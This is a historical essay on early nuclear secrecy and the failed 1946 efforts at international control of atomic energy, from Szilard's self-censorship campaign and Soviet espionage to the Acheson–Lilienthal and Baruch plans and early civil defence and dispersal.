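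Weart judges that Szilard very nearly succeeded, which seems too generous. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although physicists thought it so distant that the next generation would have to build it. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Few laboratories were equipped to measure how many neutrons fission released, so a ban on publication could have hidden that number for a while, but it couldn't have kept physicists from asking whether a chain reaction was possible.

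### How American physicists came to censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American scientists continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to help stop them, and suggested paying young physicists who gave up papers that might have established their reputations. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves, but the government itself did nothing.

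Szilard therefore tried to prevent publication one paper at a time. He withheld his own reactor calculations and persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause fission, but the reaction stops if the moderator absorbs too many of them. Anderson and Fermi found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied.

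In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner predicted that uranium-238, the common isotope, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn in steps into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner was thinking of a way to get energy from ordinary uranium, but Szilard saw that the new element would make isotope separation unnecessary. He wrote back implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, though none yet existed, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

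Szilard missed a letter that the *Physical Review* published on 15 June, in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson described creating neptunium, the first step in Turner's process. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a National Research Council committee. Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate sensitive ones to a limited group, and he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates.

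Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled the publication of American fission research, still without government involvement. Seaborg's team at Berkeley submitted letters on the discovery of plutonium, but according to a book review in Inference (2021), the details did not appear until after the war. Breit's plan resembled the one that had failed in 1939, but Breit had an official position and German troops were now overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure.

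### Whether secrecy slowed Germany

The best evidence that secrecy worked is Germany's decision to give up on graphite for its reactors. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen found that the purest graphite Germany made in bulk absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce and came mainly from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite's neutron absorption might have changed the course of the war, and Ord thinks that withholding it probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water.

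However, Ord also reports that in 1940 Soviet scientists published accurate graphite measurements in the *Physical Review*, a prominent journal, and the Germans do not appear to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who already had a Nobel Prize, might have attracted more attention.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They argue that Germany was right to reject the graphite it had. Physicists express the chance that a nucleus will capture a neutron as an area, here measured in millibarns, and a good moderator needs a low value. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns for German graphite. He burned a sample, attributed 1.7 to the impurities in the ash, and concluded that carbon accounted for the remaining 7.5. Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 for carbon, and the modern value is 3.2.

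The missing impurity was boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Some of the boron escaped as gas when Bothe burned the sample, a process scientists did not understand until the 1950s. Both the Germans and the Americans also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their results wrong by about a fifth. After correcting for this, Park and colleagues give German graphite a value of 7.7 and the American grades values from 4.1 to 5.5. German graphite was unsuitable, as Bothe had concluded, although he was wrong about carbon itself.

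The Americans had purer raw material. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025) reports that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and that graphite became practical only after the Americans found a low-boron petroleum coke in Pennsylvania later that year. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and German manufacturers increasingly used coke made from coal.

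If Fermi's figure had been published, the Germans might still have learned from it that the impurities were the problem. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment, and Germany abandoned graphite anyway in February 1942. Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results. Even if he had, the Germans would have needed a source of pure coke.

Withholding Turner's paper probably gained little time against Germany. According to Ord, the Germans worked out the theory of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. The Soviets, by then an ally, did not learn of the idea until 1943, so the secrecy may have delayed them more than it delayed Germany.

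Germany's failure also had causes unrelated to American secrecy. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* describes historian Mark Walker's view that Nazi officials and German scientists did not think they could build a bomb in time for the war. Historians have generally read the secretly recorded conversations of captured German scientists as confirming this. A better moderator might have made those scientists more optimistic, so this explanation is not completely separate from secrecy. Grace's study, as MIRI summarizes it, seems about right in concluding that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, but may not have mattered much because it was already far behind for other reasons.

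It was still sensible to withhold the papers in 1940, because physicists who needed the results could read them privately and nobody knew how far German research had got.

### What silence revealed and what spies took

The secrecy also revealed information. Ord writes that the Soviets realized in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had started to disappear from the journals. They would have had to infer this quickly, since Breit's censorship began only that summer. Eventually anyone could have noticed the change, because TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared monthly instead of twice a month.

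Deleting a secret could also draw attention to it. The first edition of Smyth's official account, released in August 1945, contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, which the government had meant to keep secret. The government cut the sentence from the next edition, and the Soviets found the change by comparing the two versions sentence by sentence. American physicists outside the project could also deduce sensitive information, as a group in Pennsylvania did starting from an official report, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

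Once the United States had bombed Hiroshima, it could no longer hide that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, any country that started a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Afterwards the Soviets knew that they would succeed with enough effort, and they immediately expanded their programme.

The Soviets got many of the details from spies. They had studied only reactors that mixed uranium and moderator evenly, and had concluded in 1940 that these needed enriched uranium. In March 1943 a spy, possibly the German physicist Klaus Fuchs, reported that reactors could run on natural uranium. The Soviets then worked out almost at once that they should arrange the uranium in separate lumps. They learned about plutonium from reports that same month, and only then found McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium, published nearly three years earlier.

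Fuchs worked at Los Alamos from 1944, and in October 1945 he gave the Soviets a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. One Soviet participant said that spying yielded 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Ord cites a common estimate that it saved the Soviets one to two years. Recruiters rarely persuaded the physicists who helped them with offers of money, and did better by appealing to the good of the world. The Soviet Union was also an American ally at the time.

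### The dispute over what secrecy achieved

Ord estimates that important ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's would have almost no lead time for safety work. He acknowledges that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and that they had unusual advantages, including sympathizers in the West.

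His conclusion has another problem. Even with Fuchs's description, the Soviets did not explode a bomb until 1949, because they were short of uranium and had to build reactors and chemical plants. The United States therefore kept some of its lead even after the ideas leaked, though a leak could shrink a lead much more where ideas are the main thing a rival lacks.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) focuses more on how secrecy affected the government that imposed it. Officials deferred to Groves because they assumed he knew things they didn't. They could not properly debate his belief that the American monopoly would last for decades, and Truman accepted it. In January 1946 military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Zaidi and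 Dafoe also think secrecy may have deepened distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union, although they note that secret talks can sometimes make cooperation easier.

These harms came mainly from state classification. Breit's committee, by contrast, circulated papers for comment. The physicists decided together what was dangerous, so no official could win an argument by claiming to know something everyone else was forbidden to see.

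Wellerstein told Grace that the voluntary system gradually became civilian government secrecy and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. He considers Szilard's part in creating the institutions of secrecy more important than his patent or the letter to Roosevelt. The people who built these institutions expected them to be temporary, and even the military planners thought that most of the secrecy would end soon after the war. By late 1944, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the project's secrecy rules were preventing Szilard from challenging Groves's estimate of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb.

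## The case for international control and its failure

After Hiroshima, the scientists were free to dispute Groves's estimate in public, though at first they held back. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, writes that the War Department asked them for restraint and that their new associations kept publicly quiet for two months. When they did speak, they called for international control. Their argument had four premises:

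1. The secret of the bomb will not last.
2. No country can monopolise the raw materials.
3. There is no adequate defence against atomic bombs.
4. An arms race between nations will end in war.

If all four claims are true, a country cannot make itself safe by keeping its knowledge secret, hoarding uranium, building defences or staying ahead. The scientists concluded that nations should give up dangerous nuclear work and let an international body do it for them.

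Governments accepted much of the early warnings about atomic weapons. On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly declared that no adequate military defence against these weapons was possible and that no single nation could have a monopoly on them.

### The objections to each premise

Groves rejected the first premise because he thought Soviet industry was too far behind. In 1948 he compared it to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many officials also thought the war had left the Soviet Union too poor to afford a bomb. But by an estimate that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman, the Soviet economy of 1946 was roughly fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union showed that it could build a bomb when it tested one in 1949.

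A better objection was that the United States would keep its lead after losing its monopoly. Many Americans expected to stay ahead for decades in the number and quality of their bombs and in the aircraft to carry them. The first premise doesn't answer this objection, so the scientists needed the third. A lead is worth much less if a smaller enemy force can still destroy your cities.

Groves had a separate reason to doubt the second premise, but he treated it as a state secret. The United States and its allies were buying up uranium through the Combined Development Trust, and in December 1945 he claimed that the Trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. He believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, which it could not exploit quickly without a revolution in extraction. He underestimated how much good ore the Soviets could get. His percentage also covered only the output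 of existing mines, which is a poor guide to how much uranium a determined government might find.

The scientists' second premise, that the United States could not monopolise uranium, doesn't rule out a monopoly by an international authority. The authority would have had a legal right to survey and mine in every country, including the Soviet Union, while the United States could only buy from countries willing to sell.

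Few people challenged the third premise. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the study behind the official American proposal, described it as accepted "without essential reservation", though it left the question open for the remote future. But much depends on the meaning of "adequate". At a public hearing in late 1945, Groves shocked his audience by remarking that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. Yet someone who expects the country to survive such a war has a reason to try to reduce that number. Later attempts to shelter cities and to intercept bombers and missiles tested how far it could be reduced.

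The fourth premise is the weakest. Franck and his colleagues had argued that a country afraid of being outnumbered might strike first. This shows how an arms race could lead to war, but not that it must. American officials objected that as long as war with the Soviet Union remained possible, they needed the bomb to deter it and to defend Europe with a much smaller army. In a 1947 poll, most Americans said that atomic bombs made war less likely. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and the two powers did not fight a nuclear war.

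That outcome does not show that the race was safe, because it is a single run of history and includes the Cuban crisis. The scientists could have claimed only that an arms race *might* end in war, which is surely true but supports a weaker conclusion. Almost any scheme of control is worth trying if war is certain, but when war is only possible, a government has to compare the danger of the race with the danger of disarming under an agreement that the other side breaks. Officials who thought mainly in terms of national power made that comparison and preferred the race.

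The argument also has a gap, because its premises show that international control would be very useful but not that anyone could get it. Some people who shared the scientists' fears recommended preventive war instead. One listener recalled the philosopher Bertrand Russell arguing that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a far more destructive war would eventually follow, and that America should therefore attack first. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between accepting international control and having its atomic plants bombed.

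Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Truman did neither. The public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun Europe, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where the Soviet plants were.

### The scientists' campaign

The scientists became a political movement in response to a bill about domestic policy. On 3 October 1945 the War Department released the May–Johnson bill, which many scientists thought would put atomic research under military control and keep wartime secrecy in peacetime. By the end of the month, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which later became the Federation of American Scientists.

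Most of the scientists in the movement were young and had held no high position in the project. Drueding counts 23 delegates at the federation's Washington office in November, only six of whom were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence, Compton and Conant, who already had influence with the government, stayed out of the movement. Oppenheimer, Conant and Bush even supported the May–Johnson bill.

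The campaigners gave lectures, interviews and radio talks, and wrote for newspapers. They used the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a new magazine, to warn about what the bomb could do. In 1946 they published the book *One World or None*, which Drueding calls their greatest educational effort. Its title sums up their argument that the choice was between international cooperation and destruction.

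The scientists meant to frighten people. Einstein, who chaired a committee that raised money for the movement, told the public in 1946 that "mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment". Such warnings were very effective at getting attention, and within months previously unknown physicists were advising senators.

But people who feared the bomb could disagree about the remedy. In October 1945, as the campaign was starting, 67 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs, while only 17 per cent supported control through the UN Security Council. Supporters of international control considered a promise not to use the bomb nearly worthless. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada and the United States. This gave people who already feared the bomb more reason to keep it from the Russians, and support for both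 international and civilian control fell sharply.

The movement's clearest success was at home. By December 1945 the scientists and their allies had in effect defeated the May–Johnson bill. They then backed a rival bill from Senator Brian McMahon that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Congress added security provisions after the spy scare, and some scientists who objected were described as possible spies. Truman signed the bill in August 1946, creating the Atomic Energy Commission.

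Winning this fight took up the scientists' time. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more thought into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control. The domestic fight also deepened partisan divisions. Republicans and conservatives who sided with the military in it tended to do the same on international control.

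Drueding writes that international control was the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. This seems right, because they could pressure a senator through his voters but had no way to pressure Stalin. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them in August 1946 and reported that politically they were "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement had trouble getting security clearances, and a congressional committee publicly accused the physicist Edward Condon of being a security risk. By 1950 the movement had largely shut down.

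### Why inspection was not enough

By the time the scientists organised, some officials were also interested in international control. In November 1945 Bush proposed reaching it in stages, starting with shared science and ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had found that the monopoly did not make the Soviets more manageable after all, and adopted a modified version of Bush's plan. In Moscow that December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

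The United States now needed a proposal for international control. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy at the State Department. Acheson's committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public electricity authority. The others were Oppenheimer and three executives, from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. Oppenheimer taught them the physics and drafted most of the report, which they finished in about seven weeks.

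Barnard and colleagues began with the obvious idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check that nobody was building one, but they unanimously rejected it. The main problem is that peaceful and military nuclear work share most of the same steps. A reactor that produces power from uranium also produces plutonium, so an inspector who finds one cannot tell whether its owner wants electricity or bombs. The inspector has to keep judging the owner's intentions for as long as the reactor runs.

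Inspection would also require many highly capable inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, one type of factory for separating uranium-235. Inspectors would have to track scientists and probably students as well as materials. They would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But few able scientists would want a career in policing, and the consultants thought the job might attract the sort of men who had enforced Prohibition.

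Finally, inspection would increase the suspicion it was meant to reduce. Each government would know that its rivals could lawfully own plants that could quickly be converted to make bombs. Fear that the others were cheating would give each a motive to cheat, and the inspectors would spend their days questioning everyone's good faith.

### How the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have worked

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with a monopoly on all dangerous activities. They considered an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, and take over the large separation plants and reactors,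 including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that no government could get ahead of it.

This makes cheating much easier to recognise. If nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to trace where the ore goes. But if only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal whatever its purpose, and he can raise the alarm at once. Barnard and colleagues thought that a single hidden operation might escape notice, but that nobody could hide the whole chain from mine to bomb on a threatening scale. They suggested that if the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court and ask for access.

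The scheme depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can contribute only if there is uranium to start with, so a body that controlled uranium controlled everything else. Six years before the first hydrogen bomb, the consultants also wrote that nobody could maintain fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The plan could still have worked despite this mistake, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

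Nations and companies would keep the safe activities under licence, including medical and scientific uses of radioactive materials, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, the authority would mix in another isotope that spoiled it for bombs but not for generating power. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with a large technical effort. They estimated that turning the fuel from one such reactor into a small number of weapons would take two or three years.

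Other scientists, and Groves, doubted that denaturing gave much protection. Twelve days after the plan became public, the State Department announced in a press release that Groves had assembled a group of project scientists to assess denaturing (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe judge denaturing a highly speculative idea that has not worked out. This was a serious weakness in the plan but probably not a fatal one. The consultants had expected about half of all atomic power to come from denatured fuel in national or private hands. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to own most of that half as well, or go back to relying on inspectors.

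The authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They planned instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The seizure would be public, and the country would still need time to make usable bombs. Meanwhile, other countries could respond together or start to arm themselves. To lengthen that time, the authority would keep its stockpiles small, and as far as possible denatured or too dilute for a bomb.

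The plan would keep a country from secretly building bombs for a surprise attack, but it would only give other countries warning if one started an arms race openly. That race might go faster than the one the scientists feared, because several countries would begin it with working plants. The consultants accepted this because no country would begin far behind.

They said much less about how to get from an American monopoly to this balance. Control would start with raw materials, then extend to production plants and finally to explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the Americans would have to reveal just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped country up to one year of a five-year bomb programme. The United States would stop making bombs at some stage, but neither the consultants nor the committee said when. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the order of these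 steps might decide whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left the order to the negotiators. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it meant that the most careful thinkers on the subject had not worked on the question that was hardest to settle.

### Baruch's changes

In March 1946 Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier aged 75, to present the American proposal. Baruch's main qualification was that Congress and conservatives trusted him. He said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan, and he obtained the power to change it. Truman soon regretted the appointment.

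On 14 June, Baruch told the delegates to the United Nations commission that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He also said that the terror of a weapon had never stopped anyone from using it. If he was right, nations could not rely on deterrence and would have to accept control. A week later, The Spectator (1946) commented that there had been barely room for one more great speech on the subject, and asked for a truce to great speeches and a close study of the facts.

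Baruch took most of the mechanism from Acheson and Lilienthal's plan but made four important changes. He left mining and refining to private industry, under the authority's inspection or licence. This removed some of the plan's clearest warning signs, since private mines would again be legal and inspectors would have to trace where their ore went. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to prevent any country from using its Security Council veto to block that punishment.

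The last two changes are linked. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its actions, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch thought a law was of little use if the most likely offender could suspend it.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch had misunderstood the problem. If a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse, and a vote there would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the other countries would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and no veto could stop them. I think they were right, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a war against it, whatever the voting rules. Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up their veto over punishments, a large concession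 that would have added very little to American security. He had also told the American public that this demand was vital, which made it hard for him to drop.

### Gromyko's reply and the end of the talks

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order by putting disarmament first. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that members kept the agreement, and the veto would apply to everything. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law.

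The Soviet proposal relied on the kind of promise that Lilienthal's consultants had called hopeless. Nations would keep their own mines and reactors, and each government would be responsible for punishing its own violations. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have given up its whole advantage in the first three months, before anyone knew whether the committees could detect a Soviet programme. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think the Soviet government did not expect the Americans to accept and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

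The talks went on through the autumn while relations got worse. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made friendly remarks on arriving in New York and then attacked the plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer, who had done more than anyone to design the scheme, was asking Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations.

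### Why international control failed

The simplest explanation for the failure of international control is that Stalin wanted a bomb. Historians date his full commitment to building one from August 1945. He does not seem to have feared an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or make up the difference with conventional forces. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

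This evidence is fairly strong, but it has limits. Gromyko was speaking long after Stalin's death, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. Stalin also never received an offer that treated the two countries equally.

The order of steps made such an offer hard to make. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have revealed their uranium and their plants early on, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end. Wallace complained to Truman that "we are in effect asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately", meaning the state of Soviet research and the extent of Soviet uranium. If the Americans then walked out, they would have learned a great deal and given up very little. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

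The Soviets had military reasons to worry about international inspection. American planners were struggling to find targets in the Soviet Union, and an international survey would have shown them where the atomic plants were. Several prominent American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviets from getting the bomb, so Moscow could see inspections as reconnaissance for a preventive attack.

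Gromyko's plan reversed the order, so the United States would have had to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Zaidi and Dafoe call this problem a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviets to attack. Smaller steps might have reduced the problem, but only the United States had bombs, so there was no obvious way to match each concession with an equal one.

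Baruch's terms contributed less to the failure of the talks than many of his critics supposed. His demands on the veto and punishment gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse, and his survey made the order of steps more one-sided. But the plan he inherited already had the United States give up its bombs last and already required foreigners to search the Soviet Union for uranium. If Truman had sent Lilienthal instead, the talks would probably have been more polite but still failed.

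Many of the Americans were also insincere, or at least not very interested. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to any real compromise, because they expected to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Truman lost interest by mid-1946, and both governments continued the talks largely to make the other look responsible for the failure. The consultants, however, seem to have believed in their plan completely. American insincerity is a good explanation of why nobody in Washington tried harder after June 1946, but a sincere offer might also have failed.

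Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough causes that removing one would not have changed the result. They think that better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have been enough, but that very large changes might have been, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, two powers with roughly equal forces, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

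The causes of the failure were not equally important. Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors was probably enough to prevent an agreement, and so was the American refusal to disarm before inspection worked. Baruch's terms alone probably were not. Each government could also cite the other's refusal to justify its own. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the Baruch Plan revolutionary, and it was, but its greatest demands came when the two governments trusted each other least.

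### Whether an earlier approach to Stalin would have worked

Bohr had wanted the Allies to approach the Soviets about the bomb in 1944, before the Soviets could see it as a threat. The timing might have helped, because Stalin had not yet fully committed to building a bomb, the Soviets and the Western Allies were still fighting Germany together, and the quarrels over Poland, Romania and Iran had not yet damaged relations. If Stalin's programme was mainly a reaction to Hiroshima, an offer made before Hiroshima would have had a better chance than Baruch's.

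But Bohr had not worked out the stages, the verification, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons, so it is hard to say what the offer would have been. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have been more a gesture of trust than news. It could have made him less suspicious of his allies, but it would not obviously have made him willing to let foreigners inspect Soviet mines and factories, which he resisted for reasons unrelated to when he heard about the bomb.

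Stimson suggested a different approach in September 1945, just before he retired. The United States and Britain would deal with the Soviet Union directly, promise not to use the bomb, and share the peaceful uses of atomic energy if the Soviets agreed not to build a bomb. Some officials who heard the proposal thought Stimson wanted to hand over the bomb. His plan was simpler than anything that reached the United Nations, but it had no safeguards. Stalin could have accepted and continued his programme in secret, and the Americans would have had no good way of finding out.

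The closest thing to a test of how Stalin would respond to a more generous offer came in December 1945, when Byrnes took the American proposals to Moscow. They were milder than Baruch's, and they let negotiators start a new stage before finishing the previous one. Stalin agreed to set up a commission, which committed him only to talks. This was four months after Hiroshima, so it doesn't show what he would have done in 1944, but it gives little sign that he was waiting for better terms.

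An early approach to the Soviet Union was still probably worth making, because it might have made the arms race somewhat less hostile. But it could have led to international control only if the Soviet leader had been willing to open the country to inspection. When the historian Vladislav Zubok speculates about a more accommodating Soviet policy, he has to imagine that Stalin died in the autumn of 1945.

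## Shielding people and cities: shelters, evacuation and dispersal

The United States started trying to shield people from atomic weapons well before the talks on international control failed. The first attempt began in 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb exploded, and was meant to protect against a weapon that Germany turned out not to have.

### Operation Peppermint

A reactor produces intensely radioactive waste, which an enemy could scatter using ordinary bombs. In July 1942 Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, wrote to Conant that there was a real danger of Germany doing this within months. *Fears of a German dirty bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that Compton's scientists assumed the Germans were ahead and already had a reactor running. The scientists calculated that a reactor of only 100 kilowatts could produce 100,000 curies of radioactive material a day,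 as radioactive as 100 kilograms of radium.

People can't see or smell radiation, and the best protection is to leave the contaminated ground, so the Manhattan Project's precautions against a German radiological attack were mostly detectors. The project had about 48 portable survey meters by the end of 1943. It kept sets at its offices in Boston, Chicago, New York, San Francisco and Washington, trained a few officers at each to use them, and had scientists at Chicago ready to investigate an alarm. Groves rejected warning the public because he thought a German attack on America too unlikely.

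By early 1944 he was more worried about the coming invasion of Normandy, and he sent an officer to brief its commander, General Eisenhower. Eisenhower's staff then prepared a plan called Operation Peppermint. The United States shipped 11 survey meters, one Geiger counter and 1,500 packets of photographic film, which darkens when radiation strikes it. It kept another 25 meters, five Geiger counters and 1,500 film packets at home, ready to fly over. Army doctors received a letter asking them to report cases of a "mild disease of unknown etiology" whose symptoms were those of radiation sickness. Teams rehearsed with the equipment and checked German bomb craters in Britain, but found nothing.

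This early attempt at shielding was very small, with a dozen instruments for an invasion force of well over 100,000 men, and secrecy weakened it further. Eisenhower reported in May 1944 that he had told only a few people about the danger, and that no commander taking part in the landing knew of it. If the Germans had contaminated a beach, the officers on it would not have known what was making their men ill. Wellerstein points out that the Americans could hardly prepare for radioactive poisons without revealing that they were working on atomic energy.

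### What Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed

Frisch and Peierls had thought in 1940 that no shelters would work on a large scale. The first evidence was somewhat more encouraging. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in June 1946 that a few hundred people in tunnel shelters at Nagasaki had survived, even close to the point beneath the explosion. Carefully built shelters in Hiroshima and Nagasaki stood up well to the bombs, but they were empty because the attacks were a surprise.

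Solid walls also stopped radiation. In Hiroshima, people inside a concrete building 3,600 feet from ground zero showed no signs of radiation sickness, while people in wooden buildings at a similar distance fell ill. The investigators thought that reinforced concrete buildings could protect their contents at distances of about 2,000 feet or more. Building this way would add 10 to 15 per cent to the usual cost, about as much as earthquake protection added in California.

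The layout of the two cities also affected how much harm the bombs did. Nagasaki was more densely built up and the bomb dropped on it was more powerful, but only about half as many people died there. The Survey attributed this mainly to the gaps between Nagasaki's built-up districts, which meant that much of the bomb's energy went into hills, water and empty land. Hiroshima's people lived close together around the centre. The city's hospitals were also in the middle and were seriously damaged, while its large factories escaped serious damage because they stood on the edge of the city.

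The Survey therefore advised the United States to locate new factories, government offices and hospitals away from crowded centres, and to keep reserve stocks of medical supplies and critical materials. It said a national civil defence organisation should train mobile rescue and firefighting units, and plan how to evacuate people who did not need to stay in threatened cities and quickly build shelters for those who did. The investigators thought some of this would cost little if the government started early. For example, the Veterans' Administration could choose scattered sites for the hospitals it was already about to build.

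They wrote that such measures would be "ineffectual palliatives" against full and sustained attacks. American cities were also poorly suited to protecting people. Only about 2 per cent of New York's buildings belonged to the category that included blast-resistant ones, and Manhattan in the daytime held about four times as many people per square mile as the centre of Hiroshima. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had exploded high in the air, so the two cities offered little evidence about the radioactive dust that a bomb produces when it bursts near the ground.

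### How much dispersal could achieve

Franck and his colleagues had made the case for dispersal a year earlier. They estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb could destroy about 3 square miles of a city. An enemy could easily find a hundred areas of 5 square miles each, 500 square miles in all, whose destruction would do enormous harm to the United States. But the country covers about 3 million square miles, so in principle it could spread out its people and industry until no 500 square miles were important enough to attack.

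Destroying 500 square miles would take about 167 bombs of 20 kilotons each. Franck and his colleagues expected that within a decade a single bomb could destroy over ten square miles, so 50 or fewer would be enough. They wrote that dispersal would considerably reduce the temptation to attack as long as bombs remained scarce.

The hydrogen bomb reduced the number much further. By the cube-root rule for blast distance, the destroyed area grows roughly with the yield to the power 2/3. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons, the destroyed area in square miles is about

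3 × (*Y* / 20)^(2/3).

A one-megaton bomb therefore destroys about 41 square miles, so 12 or 13 would be enough to destroy 500 square miles. A 15-megaton bomb destroys about 248 square miles, so two would be enough. The two large bombs would release nine times as much energy as the 167 small ones, so they are less efficient. But an attacker would find it much easier to get two bombers through than 167.

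This calculation slightly understates the value of dispersal, because it assumes that the 500 square miles lie in large solid blocks. A one-megaton bomb destroys a circle about seven miles across, and a 15-megaton bomb destroys one about eighteen miles across. If the hundred targets of five square miles each were more than eighteen miles apart, the attacker would still need about a hundred bombs and would waste most of their power on farmland. Dispersal could therefore have cancelled much of the advantage of bigger bombs, though it was much less useful once there were thousands of them.

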